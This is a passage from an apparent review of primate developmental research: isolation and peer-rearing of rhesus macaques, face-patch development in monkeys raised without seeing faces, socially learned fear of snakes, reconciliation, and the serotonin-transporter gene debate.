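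The poorer results in adults are also consistent with a sensitive period, but the adults differed from the young isolates in more than age. They had spent ten years or more alone in cages, repeating abnormal habits. Strongin's female also started therapy long after her isolation chamber was opened, while the young isolates started almost immediately. To separate the effect of age from the effect of years alone in a cage, researchers would have to isolate monkeys for the same length of time, raise some of them afterward in calm conditions that gave them little chance to develop such habits, and start the same therapy at different ages.

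## Which responses appear without companions and which need them

Isolation removes almost every experience at once, so it can't show which one a particular response depends on. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers removed or added one kind of experience and tested one response, which can show whether the response needs that experience. In a few of these, they also gave different monkeys different company or examples, which helps to show whether the experience only allowed the response to develop or also shaped it.

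### Threatening faces

In *Monkeys Reared in Isolation with Pictures as Visual Input*, Gene Sackett (1966) tested whether a monkey needs to meet other monkeys before a threatening face frightens it. He raised eight rhesus monkeys in isolation from birth to nine months, and colored slides were the only varied things they saw. Some slides showed monkeys threatening, playing or exploring, some showed infants, and others showed no monkeys. In some sessions, the monkeys could turn on a slide by touching a lever.

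The young monkeys explored, played and called most when they saw slides of infants or of threatening monkeys. From about 80 to 120 days of age, the threat slides also disturbed them, and they rarely touched the lever that showed those slides. Sackett concluded that the fear was inborn and appeared at a set age.

The lever results are especially useful because they show what the monkeys chose to avoid as well as what upset them. No monkey had ever attacked them, so they can't have learned the fear that way. Sudden novelty is also a poor explanation, because they had been seeing slides for weeks. The fear may have faded after 120 days because nothing bad ever followed a threat.

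Research on monkeys with mothers found similar timing. Ned Kalin and colleagues reported in 1991 that at 9 to 12 weeks, a range that includes 80 days, infant rhesus monkeys began to adjust their defensive behavior depending on whether a human intruder was staring at them.

Sackett's experiment had only eight monkeys, and it doesn't show what they recognized. A threatening rhesus monkey stares with its mouth open, and an infant might be afraid of staring eyes without understanding that an attack could follow.

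The timing of this fear may help explain why three months of total isolation did less lasting harm than six. Harlow's three-month isolates left their chambers at about 90 days, when the fear was just appearing, and could immediately start learning which threats mattered. The six-month isolates stayed alone for about three more months.

### Reading another monkey's face

Recognizing another monkey's fear and acting on it seems to need more experience. Miller, Caul and Mirsky (1967), in *Communication of Affects between Feral and Socially Isolated Monkeys*, tested this with a task that two monkeys had to solve together. Each monkey first learned on its own to press a lever when a signal warned of an electric shock. The researchers then put two monkeys in separate rooms. One could see the signal but had no lever, while the other had the lever but could see only the first monkey's face, on a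 television screen. If the second monkey noticed the change in its partner's face and pressed the lever in time, neither got a shock.

Wild-born monkeys could use another monkey's facial expression as a warning to press a lever and avoid a shock, but monkeys that had spent their first year in total isolation did badly at this. The isolated monkeys had already learned to press the lever in response to a signal, so they understood that part of the task and were motivated to avoid the shock.

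The study included only a few isolates, and they differed from the wild-born monkeys in much more than social experience. They may also have avoided looking at the screen. A monkey that is afraid of faces could fail the task even if it would understand an expression after looking at it for long enough.

An isolate's difficulty with this task is compatible with Sackett's result. Sackett's infants were afraid of slides of threatening monkeys, but slides of frightened monkeys didn't disturb them in the same way. Miller's monkeys had to notice that another animal was afraid of something else. A monkey may therefore be born ready to fear a threat but have to learn what another monkey's fear predicts.

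Monkeys seem to need less experience to produce expressions than to use them. Young stumptail macaques kept alone until three months of age could make all the communication signals that one experimenter looked for.

Miller's task tested whether monkeys could read a face, not whether they cared about the other animal. Pressing the lever spared both monkeys, so even a selfish monkey had reason to press it. Jules Masserman and colleagues used a better test of caring in 1964, when they found that most of their rhesus monkeys would go hungry rather than pull a chain that delivered food but shocked another monkey. Isolates would be difficult to assess even with that test, because a monkey that can't tell that another is suffering has no reason to stop pulling the chain.

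### Monkeys that never saw a face

Caregivers who hide their faces can still feed and play with an infant, so researchers can keep it from seeing faces without depriving it of company.

For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised about ten infant Japanese macaques without letting them see any faces for 6 to 24 months. When he tested them with photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both species apart. He then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. The monkeys could soon tell apart only faces of the species they had seen, and they had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other species.

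Sugita concluded that monkeys are born with a broad ability to process faces and that early experience narrows it. The month of exposure is a good example of instructive experience, because monkeys with the same earlier upbringing developed different abilities depending on which faces they saw.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion about what is inborn in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They wore welders' masks while hand-raising three rhesus monkeys, which they compared with four that had lived with other monkeys. Staff played with the masked-reared infants several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved in response to them. The infants could also hear and smell other monkeys from behind a curtain.

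The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to look for face patches, small areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, had found that these patches emerge over a normally raised macaque's first year, as the areas respond less and less to other objects. All four control monkeys had clear face patches by 200 days of age, but the three monkeys raised without faces had either weak, inconsistent patches or none.

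Their visual systems were otherwise normal. They had the usual areas for bodies and scenes, though their areas for hands were, on average, larger than the controls'. Hands had been the most important body parts they saw, since people wearing gloves fed and played with them.

The monkeys' eye movements followed the same pattern. When Arcaro's group showed them 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces and all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. If upbringing made no difference, the chance that the three monkeys who looked more at hands would be the three deprived ones is 1 in 35. That is fairly good evidence for so few animals, and it is the lowest probability a comparison of three monkeys with four can give.

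### How a face preference and missing face areas can both be real

An inborn preference for faces doesn't require face patches. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, distinguish detecting that something is a face from learning to tell faces apart. Detection needs only a rough pattern, such as two dark spots above a third. An evolutionarily older part of the brain, below the cortex, might respond to that pattern from birth and turn the infant's eyes toward it. The infant would then see many faces, and this experience would build the face patches.

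On this account, monkeys raised without seeing faces could have the inborn face detector but never develop face patches, because the detector had no faces to respond to.

The best evidence for an inborn face detector comes from other species. Human babies prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth, and newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer them without having seen a face. Kobylkov and Vallortigara's group recorded neurons in inexperienced chicks that responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to an upside-down one.

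The evidence in monkeys is less direct. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* describes a midbrain area in adult macaques that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects in under 50 milliseconds. If newborns have the same response, it could explain why they look at faces before they have face patches. But the response depends on signals that pass through the visual cortex, so it isn't entirely separate from the cortical system. Nobody had shown that it is present at birth, either. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, point out that scans of infant macaques showed no preference for faces in two of the other candidate areas, although negative results from infant scans are weak evidence.

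Arcaro's group thinks that no special face detector is necessary. In their account, a newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field, and the part that handles the center of gaze favors small, curved shapes. Faces become rewarding because they come with food and attention, so the infant looks straight at them. This repeatedly activates that part of the map, which gradually specializes in faces. The same process could explain why young monkeys trained to recognize human symbols develop brain areas for those symbols, in much the same place in each monkey.

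Powell and colleagues argue that this explanation leaves out why infants want to look at faces. They suggest that infants look for friendly interaction with someone who responds to them, and normally find it by looking at faces. If so, Arcaro's monkeys may have looked at hands because the hands responded to them. This is close to Arcaro's explanation, but it starts from an interest in company instead of reward in general. It would also mean that infants are born with this interest but learn its usual target, much as they became attached to whatever soft object they grew up with.

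There seem to be limits on what can replace a face. The hand areas in the deprived monkeys were in roughly their usual place and hadn't taken over the area where face patches normally form. Powell and colleagues take this as evidence that looking at hands often isn't enough to turn a face area into a hand area, though they note that hands and faces also differ in shape.

### Why the looking results differ

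The inborn-detector account explains the missing face patches, but not why Sugita's monkeys preferred faces and Arcaro's didn't. Arcaro and colleagues think Sugita found less than he claimed. Sugita's deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. Both results were significant in his control monkeys.

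This criticism makes Sugita's evidence for an inborn preference much weaker, but it isn't evidence against one. A small experiment can easily miss a moderate preference, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

The tests also differed. Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro mainly compared faces with hands. A monkey with a slight inborn interest in faces could still look more at hands, which it had depended on all its life.

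Age is another possible reason for Arcaro's result. His group didn't show the deprived monkeys any faces until they were at least 90 days old, to avoid spoiling the deprivation. In human babies, the early preference for simple face patterns fades over the first months. If macaques have a similar preference, it may have disappeared before Arcaro's group looked for it. This can't explain Sugita's result, though, because his monkeys were at least six months old.

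The species might also differ. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, reports that Japanese macaques raised without faces stayed interested in both human and monkey faces, while rhesus macaques strongly preferred their own species by three months of age. It also cites evidence for a rough inborn representation of faces in three-week-old rhesus monkeys that had no experience of faces. Testing both species in their first weeks with the same pictures would help to settle the disagreement.

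The evidence that monkeys must see faces to develop face patches is stronger, but it may not apply to people. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. The area that normally specializes in seen faces responded selectively to the touched ones. These people had presumably touched faces before and had spent their lives in company, so the result rules out a need for sight but not for social experience.

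Seeing faces later didn't fully make up for the monkeys' early deprivation. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys. These areas may have a sensitive period, or the monkeys' visual experience may still have differed in some important way.

Arcaro and colleagues report that the three monkeys they raised without seeing faces fitted in normally when they joined groups of juveniles. Monkeys isolated for a year hadn't seen faces either, but they did terribly with others. Unlike the isolates, Arcaro's monkeys had people who played with them every day. Three animals are too few to rule out subtle problems, but not seeing faces can't be the main reason that isolates are so socially impaired.

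### Learning what to fear

Experiments on monkeys' fear of snakes come closer to showing how companions can affect what a monkey values. Wild-born rhesus monkeys are usually terrified of snakes, even after many years in a laboratory, while most laboratory-born monkeys show little fear. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues tested whether monkeys could learn this fear by watching other monkeys.

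The researchers measured fear by putting food on the far side of a clear box that held a real snake, a toy snake or a harmless object. A frightened monkey took a long time to reach over the snake or refused to. In another test, the monkeys could choose how close to stay to different objects.

In the first experiment, reported in 1984, six young monkeys watched their wild-born parents react fearfully to snakes. The young monkeys had grown up with these parents but had not been afraid of snakes beforehand. Five of the six quickly became very afraid, and their fear had not noticeably faded three months later. Later experiments got similar results when young monkeys watched unrelated monkeys, so they don't have to learn the fear from a parent.

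Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They edited videotapes of frightened monkeys to change what the monkeys appeared to be reacting to. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that watched these tapes had learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not artificial flowers or a toy rabbit.

In a further experiment, each monkey saw both objects. Some watched a model that feared the snake and was calm with the flowers, and these learned to fear snakes. Others saw the reverse and didn't learn to fear either object. To test whether the flowers were just harder to notice or remember, the researchers also used the videotaped snakes and flowers as cues in a problem with a food reward. Monkeys learned about as quickly with both, so they could learn about flowers but didn't easily connect them with fear.

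Seeing a frightened monkey strongly influenced what the observers feared, but apparently only for objects that monkeys are disposed to fear. The observers did not learn to fear flowers, but the groups were small, and a longer or more dramatic demonstration might have worked. The crocodile and rabbit results make chance a less likely explanation, since the laboratory-raised observers had no more reason to know about crocodiles than about rabbits.

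Watching calm companions can also keep a monkey from learning to fear snakes. In 1986, Mineka and Cook let eight monkeys watch others behave calmly around snakes before showing them monkeys that were frightened of snakes. Six of the eight did not become afraid. Monkeys that had only spent time near snakes, without a calm companion to watch, were not protected. The example a monkey saw first therefore affected what it learned from a later one, which is strong evidence that the experience was instructive.

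Laboratory-raised monkeys show some wariness of snakes before they see a frightened companion. Nelson, Shelton and Kalin (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Responses of Naive Rhesus Monkeys to Snakes*, found that most laboratory-born monkeys became slightly more inhibited when they first saw a snake. A few reacted as strongly as wild-born monkeys, but their fear faded quickly. Companions may therefore strengthen and prolong an existing wariness rather than create a new fear.

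Monkeys may also be able to acquire the fear without social learning. *Recognition of Visual Pattern Components in Squirrel Monkeys* cites experiments suggesting that squirrel monkeys and rhesus monkeys need social experience to recognize snakes. But Nobuo Masataka reported in 1993 that laboratory-born squirrel monkeys that ate live insects feared snakes, while those fed no insects did not. Handling small moving animals was apparently enough for the monkeys to develop the fear.

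The monkeys that learned from Mineka and Cook's models weren't isolates, and they could recognize fear in another monkey's face. If isolates can't do this, as Miller's results suggest, they might not learn much from the same videotapes. Monkeys would then need ordinary company first to learn to recognize fear in others, and later to see examples of what to fear.

### Learning to make peace

*Modification of Reconciliation Behavior through Social Experience* (de Waal and Johanowicz, 1993) tested whether companions could change how monkeys treat each other after a fight. Primatologists call friendly contact between former opponents soon after a fight "reconciliation," and they compare its rate with how often the same animals make contact at other times. Stumptail macaques are more tolerant than rhesus macaques and reconcile much more often.

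In one experiment, young rhesus monkeys lived with young stumptails for five months, while controls lived only with other rhesus monkeys. The rhesus monkeys with stumptail companions gradually came to reconcile about as often as the stumptails did, and they still reconciled more than the controls after the stumptails left.

De Waal described the stumptails that lived with the rhesus monkeys as dominant but relaxed, and they mostly ignored the rhesus monkeys' threats. The rhesus monkeys made peace more often, but in their own species' way. They didn't take up the stumptails' characteristic gestures, such as holding another monkey's hips to reassure it.

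This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation. The rhesus monkeys may have learned from the stumptails that approaching an opponent after a fight was safe and usually went well, and then acted on that expectation even with other rhesus monkeys. This would be instructive experience. Alternatively, five months of calm company may have made them less fearful, so that a tendency they already had appeared more often, which is closer to enabling experience.

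Researchers could separate these explanations by housing some rhesus monkeys with calm companions that rarely reconcile. If the rhesus monkeys still reconciled more often, calm companions would be enough to produce the change. If they didn't, the stumptails' example or their responses after fights must have mattered.

The most interesting result is that the rhesus monkeys remained more conciliatory after the stumptails left, but it is difficult to interpret statistically. Reconciling takes two monkeys, and every monkey in a group affects the others, so if a few became more conciliatory, their companions might have followed. The group therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of monkeys tested independently. The best check would be to repeat the experiment with many separate groups.

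Other evidence suggests that rhesus monkeys also need early company to reconcile normally. Kempes and colleagues reported in 2009, in *Socially Deprived Rhesus Macaques Fail to Reconcile*, that monkeys with a deprived upbringing did not make up after fights. The kind of early company affects how often monkeys reconcile.

It is reasonable to call the stumptails' effect a change in social norms if a norm is just what members of a group usually do. The evidence is much weaker if a norm also requires members to expect others to follow it, or to object when they don't. Still, the peacemaking and snake experiments come closest in this research to showing that monkeys acquire norms, likes or fears from their companions. Both also built on responses the monkeys could already show, since rhesus monkeys sometimes reconcile without stumptails and can be slightly wary of a snake without seeing another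 monkey's fear.

The table includes two results from earlier experiments, attachment to cloth and rough play in males that had only female therapists.

| Response | Experience removed or added | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to something soft | No mother, but different soft objects | Infants became attached to the object they had | Present without companions; experience determined the object |
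| Fear of threatening faces | No live monkeys, only slides | Fear appeared at about 80 days | Present without companions |
| Preference for looking at faces | No sight of faces | Sugita found a preference, but Arcaro and colleagues didn't | Disputed |
| Face patches in the brain | No sight of faces | Weak or missing | Needs sight of faces, at least in macaques |
| Telling faces of one species apart | A month of either human or monkey faces | Ability narrowed to the species seen | Given its content by experience |
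| Using another monkey's face to avoid a shock | No company in the first year | Poor performance | Needs company, but enabling and instructive effects are unseparated |
| Rough play typical of males | Female companions, but no normal males | Developed anyway | Enabled by company |
| Lasting fear of snakes | Frightened or calm models | Frightened models taught it, and calm ones often prevented it | Given its content by companions, within inborn limits |
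| Fear of flowers | Models that seemed afraid of flowers | Not learned | Not acquired from companions |
| Frequent peacemaking | Five months with stumptails | Increased, and lasted after they left | Enabled or given its content by companions; the form was already present |

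## Peer-reared monkeys and differences between species

A peer-reared infant has companions from its second month, but they are as inexperienced as it is. The infants can cling to each other and play, but they can't show each other how adults behave, and whatever frightens one probably frightens the rest. Researchers can use peer-rearing to study what a mother adds for an infant that already has company.

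Researchers turned to peer-rearing partly because total isolation caused so many kinds of damage at once that its results were hard to interpret. Laboratories also needed a way to raise infants whose mothers had rejected or injured them. Neal, Schapiro and colleagues (2024) describe in *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* how nurseries at first focused on formula, weight and cleanliness. When isolated infants developed severe abnormalities, staff added cloth surrogates, then surrogates that swayed, and also gave the infants time with age-mates.

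Peer-rearing deprives infants of more than their mothers. Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012), in *Primate evidence on the late health effects of early-life adversity*, report that infants at NICHD lived alone in the nursery until their 37th day, so they also lost five weeks of company and their mother's milk. After that, surrogate-peer-reared infants met age-mates for only two hours a day. This limit has one advantage, because infants kept together constantly tend to cling to each other instead of playing.

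### Mothers or age-mates

In 1962, the Harlows suggested in Scientific American that age-mates might matter more than mothers, after seeing infants with cloth mothers and daily playmates develop nearly normal social behavior. Wisconsin researchers also kept infants with their mothers but away from age-mates for four or eight months. These monkeys were later wary of contact and unusually aggressive. A mother alone was evidently not enough, although a mother caged with only her infant may not behave normally.

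Popular accounts, including the one from the Association for Psychological Science, still present Harlow's work mainly as evidence about mothers. John Bowlby strongly influenced this reading. His attachment theory holds that infants are born with a tendency to stay close to a caregiver and that losing the caregiver can do lasting harm. *John Bowlby and ethology* (Van der Horst, 2009) includes an interview about Bowlby and Harlow with Stephen Suomi, a former student of Harlow's who later led the NICHD research. Suomi recalls that Bowlby cited the cloth-mother experiments in a footnote before Harlow published them, and credits Harlow with providing the evidence for a biological basis of attachment.

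Bowlby influenced Harlow too. Harlow's group modeled its first short-term separations of infants from their mothers on reports about children in hospitals, and it used Bowlby's terms "protest," "despair" and "detachment" to describe the monkeys' reactions. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* cites historical research that found that Bowlby used the monkeys to support his theory while Harlow tried to fit his monkey work to Bowlby's framework. The resemblance between Bowlby's children and Harlow's monkeys is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the two men had made their discoveries independently.

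In *The Nature and Nurture of Love*, the historian Marga Vicedo argues that Bowlby and his followers misread the monkey results. She examines Bowlby's use of Harlow's experiments and Konrad Lorenz's studies of imprinting in geese, and concludes that the scientific support for attachment theory is badly flawed. In her account, Harlow's findings counted against a unique role for mothers, because a cloth figure and some playmates could replace so much of what a mother does.

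In their reply to Vicedo, *Attachment histories and futures*, the attachment researchers Duschinsky, Van Ijzendoorn and colleagues (2018) concede that most of Bowlby's ideas lacked adequate evidence when he proposed them and that he was wrong to liken daycare to life in an institution. But they object that Vicedo treats the messy origins of a theory as evidence that it is false and ignores decades of later research on children. They also point out that Bowlby denied ever claiming that only one person could mother a child.

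The reply defends attachment theory with evidence from children and doesn't defend Bowlby's use of the monkeys. Vicedo has a good case on the monkeys, because the cloth-mother experiments compared two objects and the isolation experiments removed everyone, so neither could show what a mother in particular contributes. Suomi's recollections suggest that presentation greatly influenced how people understood the work. William Mason, who helped plan the artificial mothers, wanted a plain test of food against touch and objected to putting a head on the figures. Harlow insisted on a face, and Mason left the project. Suomi thinks the face made the research seem relevant to real mothers and children.

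Bowlby and the Harlows could both have been right, because they emphasized different outcomes. Playmates might be enough for a monkey to learn to play and mate, while a mother might matter more for how easily it gets scared. Comparing peer-reared with mother-reared monkeys can test this.

### Fear, rank and alcohol

Suomi, J. Dee Higley and their colleagues made this comparison at NICHD over several decades. Peer-reared infants became strongly attached to each other, but they were more fearful than mother-reared infants and explored less. Suomi attributed this to infants being poor at reassuring each other. When researchers later grouped them with mother-reared monkeys of the same age, the peer-reared monkeys tended to rank at the bottom. Some, especially males, were also impulsively aggressive.

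Higley's group also measured alcohol consumption. According to *Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking*, 50-month-old monkeys got a sweetened 7 percent alcohol solution for an hour a day, four days a week. The peer-reared monkeys drank significantly more than the mother-reared monkeys. When the researchers isolated all the monkeys, the mother-reared group began drinking as much as the peer-reared group, whose intake didn't change.

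Ordinary life was probably already stressful for the peer-reared monkeys. *Primates in Alcohol Research* reports that more anxious adolescents also drank more alcohol under normal conditions, which is consistent with this. The peer-reared monkeys may not have increased their intake under stress because they were already drinking close to the most they would drink in an hour.

Low rank makes these results harder to interpret. A monkey at the bottom of a group gets threatened more and has less control over where it goes and what it eats, which could make it anxious however it was raised. Rearing would then cause the anxiety indirectly, by lowering the monkey's rank, and a peer-reared monkey might do better in a group where no monkey had been raised by a mother.

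### Health after the first year

Conti and colleagues analyzed the largest randomized comparison. NICHD assigned 231 rhesus monkeys born between 2002 and 2007 to one of three conditions at birth: 122 stayed with their mothers, 57 were peer-reared and 52 were surrogate-peer-reared. Conti and colleagues counted only problems recorded after the first year, when monkeys from all three conditions lived together. The records came from veterinary examinations four times a year and five-minute behavioral observations twice a year.

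The percentages below are the shares of monkeys ever recorded with each problem, calculated from the group averages and differences that Conti and colleagues report.

| Problem | Sex | Mother-reared | Peer-reared | Surrogate-peer-reared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive behavior | Male | 22% | 66% | 93% |
| Repetitive behavior | Female | 7% | 84% | 83% |
| Illness | Male | 72% | 72% | 93% |
| Illness | Female | 65% | 72% | 87% |
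| Wounds | Male | 38% | 44% | 38% |
| Wounds | Female | 51% | 76% | 57% |
| Hair loss | Male | 37% | 31% | 59% |
| Hair loss | Female | 40% | 72% | 65% |

Observers recorded repetitive behavior in 35 to 53 percent of observations of monkeys raised without mothers, depending on sex and rearing, but in under 5 percent of observations of mother-reared monkeys. The most common form was sucking fingers or toes, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a monkey was severely disturbed.

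The other effects were less consistent. After Conti and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the increase in illness was clear only in surrogate-peer-reared males, and the increases in wounds and hair loss only in peer-reared females. Peer-reared males were no more likely to fall ill than mother-reared males. Constant company may have protected them, but unlike the surrogate-peer-reared males, they also had no surrogate.

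Conti and colleagues attribute the harm to the lack of a secure attachment. They argue that formula feeding can't be the only cause, because both nursery groups drank formula and their health differed. They are right, but formula could still explain part of the difference between nursery-reared and mother-reared monkeys, and so could the five weeks that the nursery-reared monkeys spent alone. The trial is strong evidence that nursery rearing as a whole had lasting effects, but much weaker evidence about which part of it did the harm.

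Cole, Conti and colleagues (2012), in *Transcriptional modulation of the developing immune system by early life social adversity*, looked for an explanation in the immune system. They measured gene activity in the white blood cells of four-month-old monkeys, five mother-reared, four peer-reared and four surrogate-peer-reared. In each of the last two groups, about 250 gene transcripts were at least twice or at most half as active as in the mother-reared group. Genes involved in inflammation tended to be more active, and genes involved in fighting viruses less active.

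About half the changes in gene activity in the surrogate-peer-reared monkeys also appeared in the peer-reared ones, far more than the 0.1 percent that Cole and colleagues expected by chance. But they compared both groups with the same five mother-reared monkeys. If a gene was unusually inactive in those five, it would look overactive in both nursery groups, so some overlap would occur even if rearing had no effect. The similarity between the nursery groups also fits poorly with Conti's finding that only one of them had clearly more illness.

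The infants were still living in their different rearing conditions when the researchers took their blood, so the results don't show that the changes lasted. *Social environmental effects on gene regulation* (Tung and Gilad, 2013) nevertheless describes them as differences later in life.

### Odd habits with nearly normal social behavior

*Persistent effects of peer rearing* (Bauer and Baker, 2016) compared peer-reared and mother-reared rhesus monkeys housed in groups. The peer-reared monkeys showed more abnormal behavior, but friendly and aggressive behavior differed little. The extra abnormal behavior was mainly self-directed habits that caused no injury.

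Bauer and Baker's results suggest that monkeys raised only by other infants can develop ordinary social behavior without adults to teach them how to groom, threaten and get along. This supports the Harlows' view of age-mates and fits an enabling role for experience better than an instructive one. The results don't rule out later teaching. At NICHD, for example, peer-reared monkeys moved in with mother-reared ones before their first birthday and could have learned from them.

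The results are harder to reconcile with the low rank and impulsive aggression that Suomi and Higley described. One possible reason is that counting fights may miss differences in how far they escalate. Mixed groups also force monkeys with different upbringings to compete, which may expose weaknesses that don't show when every animal in a group was reared the same way.

Repetitive habits appear even with quite different procedures. At a primate center in Kunming, China, staff raised infants in pairs and moved them in with other monkeys at six or seven months. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity*, compared 14 of these monkeys with 11 mother-reared ones at two to four years of age and found that the peer-reared monkeys spent significantly longer on repetitive habits. The peer-reared monkeys were not chosen at random. About 60 percent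 were separated from their mothers because the mothers were inexperienced and might have hurt them, and others because their mothers lacked milk or refused to take them back after bad weather. Inherited temperament or early hardship could therefore account for some of the difference. Feng and colleagues also call the habits anxious behavior, but a monkey can keep rocking out of habit when it is not anxious.

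### Attention to faces, and a correction

Peer-reared monkeys might behave much like other monkeys in a group but respond differently to what they see. In 2021, Rayson and colleagues tested this in juvenile macaques by showing them a neutral face next to either a threatening face or a friendly, lip-smacking one. They compared how long each monkey looked at each face with its behavior in its group.

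Among the mother-reared monkeys, those that paid more attention to friendly faces groomed others more often and for longer. The peer-reared monkeys showed no such link. Peer-reared monkeys that looked more at threatening faces showed more signs of anxiety, a link not found in the mother-reared monkeys.

Rayson, Massera and colleagues revised these results in *Author Correction* (December 2025). Their software had counted some grooming twice and left out behavior at the beginning and end of each five-minute observation. The main pattern remained after they fixed these errors. Average grooming time per observation fell from 51 to 43 seconds for mother-reared monkeys and from 37 to 24 seconds for the others. The already weak link between friendly faces and grooming time in the "peer-reared" group fell almost to zero.

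In the correction, Rayson and colleagues also disclosed that only four of the ten "peer-reared" monkeys had lived with age-mates in the nursery. The other six were surrogate-reared and lived in individual cages. Repeating the analyses with the two types separated showed no meaningful change, but with groups of four and six, the researchers could easily have missed one. The study is therefore better evidence about growing up without a mother, and often without constant companions, than about peer-rearing.

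These are probably the animals in *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function*, which describes 11 mother-reared and 10 "peer-reared" monkeys at the same French institute. They had spent their first two years at an American center that was closing, and the French team took them in to save them from being killed for other medical research. Rules now largely prohibit separating more infants from their mothers for research, so scientists will have to learn much of what they still can about peer-rearing from existing animals and records.

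### Removing the mother but keeping older companions

A newer design removes the mother without leaving the infant to be raised by other infants. *Microglia Morphology in the Developing Primate Amygdala* (King, Abdalaziz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers in Pittsburgh randomly assigned rhesus infants to be separated from their mothers at one week or one month of age, or to stay with them for at least three months. After about a week alone learning to use a bottle, the separated infants lived in a pen with several older monkeys and had a soft toy.

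In earlier research with this design, Sabatini and colleagues (2007) found that the infants' behavior depended on the age at which they were separated from their mothers. Those separated at one week had less social contact and comforted themselves more, for example by sucking their thumbs. Those separated at one month sought more comfort from other monkeys. Apparently, losing a mother can make an infant withdraw from company or want more of it, depending on whether it has had a few weeks to learn that another monkey's touch is comforting. The isolation experiments rarely managed to measure such differences in what infants wanted.

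King and colleagues examined the brains of 23 monkeys from this research. In both separation groups, immune cells called microglia were larger and more branched in part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The change was still present in monkeys four to five years old, even though they had lived with other monkeys almost all their lives. Microglia help to prune connections between nerve cells, so the change could affect behavior, but nobody has shown that these cells caused the infants' withdrawal or clinging.

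### A gene that seemed to matter only without a mother

Monkeys raised the same way don't all develop alike, and NICHD researchers thought one gene might help explain why. The gene codes for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Part of the gene has a long form and a less active short form. Maestripieri found the short form more often in abusive mothers.

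Bennett and colleagues reported in 2002 that peer-reared monkeys with a short copy of the serotonin transporter gene had less of a serotonin breakdown product in their spinal fluid than peer-reared monkeys with two long copies. The gene made no such difference among mother-reared monkeys. In 2004, Barr and colleagues found similar patterns in infants' hormonal response to separation and in how much alcohol females drank. Being raised by a mother seemed to protect infants from a genetic risk.

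At about the same time, Caspi and colleagues (2003) made a similar claim about people. In a group of 847 New Zealanders, stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in those with the short form of the gene. The idea became very popular, but large samples did not support it. Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with more than 14,000 people in 2009 and found no interaction between the gene and stress. A later collaboration reanalyzed data from about 39,000 people according to a plan fixed in advance and didn't find one either. In 2019, Border and colleagues used samples of up to 443,000 people and found no support for a role in depression for this gene or 17 others that depression researchers had often studied.

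A claim that a gene matters only after a bad upbringing needs a lot of animals to test. Suppose there are four equal groups, one for each combination of rearing and gene form, with n monkeys in each, and that scores within a group have standard deviation σ. The standard error of the average effect of rearing is

σ/√n,

but the interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is

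2σ/√n.

Researchers need four times as many monkeys to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect of rearing. The short form is also the less common one in rhesus monkeys, so the groups that carry it are small.

The failed human studies don't prove the monkey results wrong. Losing a mother at birth is much more drastic than most of the events in the human studies, and researchers could control the monkeys' environment and measure their biology directly. But the monkey studies were far smaller than the human ones, and researchers could choose among many outcomes to report. Without a large replication, the idea that mothers protect infants against this gene is best treated as unconfirmed. The average effects of rearing in the randomized trial don't depend on this idea.

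### Baboons raised in a nursery

Neal and colleagues studied 231 olive baboons at a breeding colony in Texas, 88 of them nursery-reared. Staff had taken these infants from their mothers within a day of birth and put them in incubators with a hanging cloth surrogate. The infants spent half an hour a day with age-mates in the third week and whole days with them by the eighth, and lived with them full time from the twelfth. They joined the main colony at age two.

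Among adult baboons, an average of 95 percent of births to nursery-reared females were successful, compared with 96 percent for mother-reared females. Injuries were about equally common in the two groups. The nursery-reared baboons weighed slightly less and had lower heart rates.

The results on mothering are encouraging but limited. The figures work out to only ten cases in which a mother neglected or rejected her infant, six of them involving mother-reared females. One nursery-reared female accounted for three of the other four. Of the 22 infants that died before age one, about 15 had mother-reared mothers. Neal and colleagues listed these counts without testing them statistically, and with so few cases, even a doubling of the risk could go undetected.

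Neal and colleagues suggest that baboons may be more resistant to abnormal rearing than other primates. Rhesus females with a similar background do seem to fare worse, since peer-reared females in the breeding colony described earlier lost more of their infants. But the baboons' nursery was modern, and staff checked each animal's behavior before moving it to the next stage. The two groups of baboons also came from different colonies, since only the mother-reared ones were born in the pathogen-free colony where the study took place. A fair test of the species difference would require raising rhesus monkeys and baboons in the same nursery.

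Neal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which nursery-reared baboons were as friendly as others after three months of age but remained more aggressive and showed more abnormal behavior well into adulthood. The nursery-reared baboons also tended to die younger.

### The same isolation in three macaques

Gene Sackett and colleagues compared species more directly in *Social isolation rearing effects in monkeys vary with genotype* (1981), which covered rhesus, pigtail and crab-eating macaques that had gone through similar isolation. The rhesus monkeys developed many self-directed habits, explored little and had poor social behavior. Pigtails developed few of these habits and explored fairly normally, but were still socially impaired. Crab-eating macaques had some abnormal habits, but their social behavior was close to normal.

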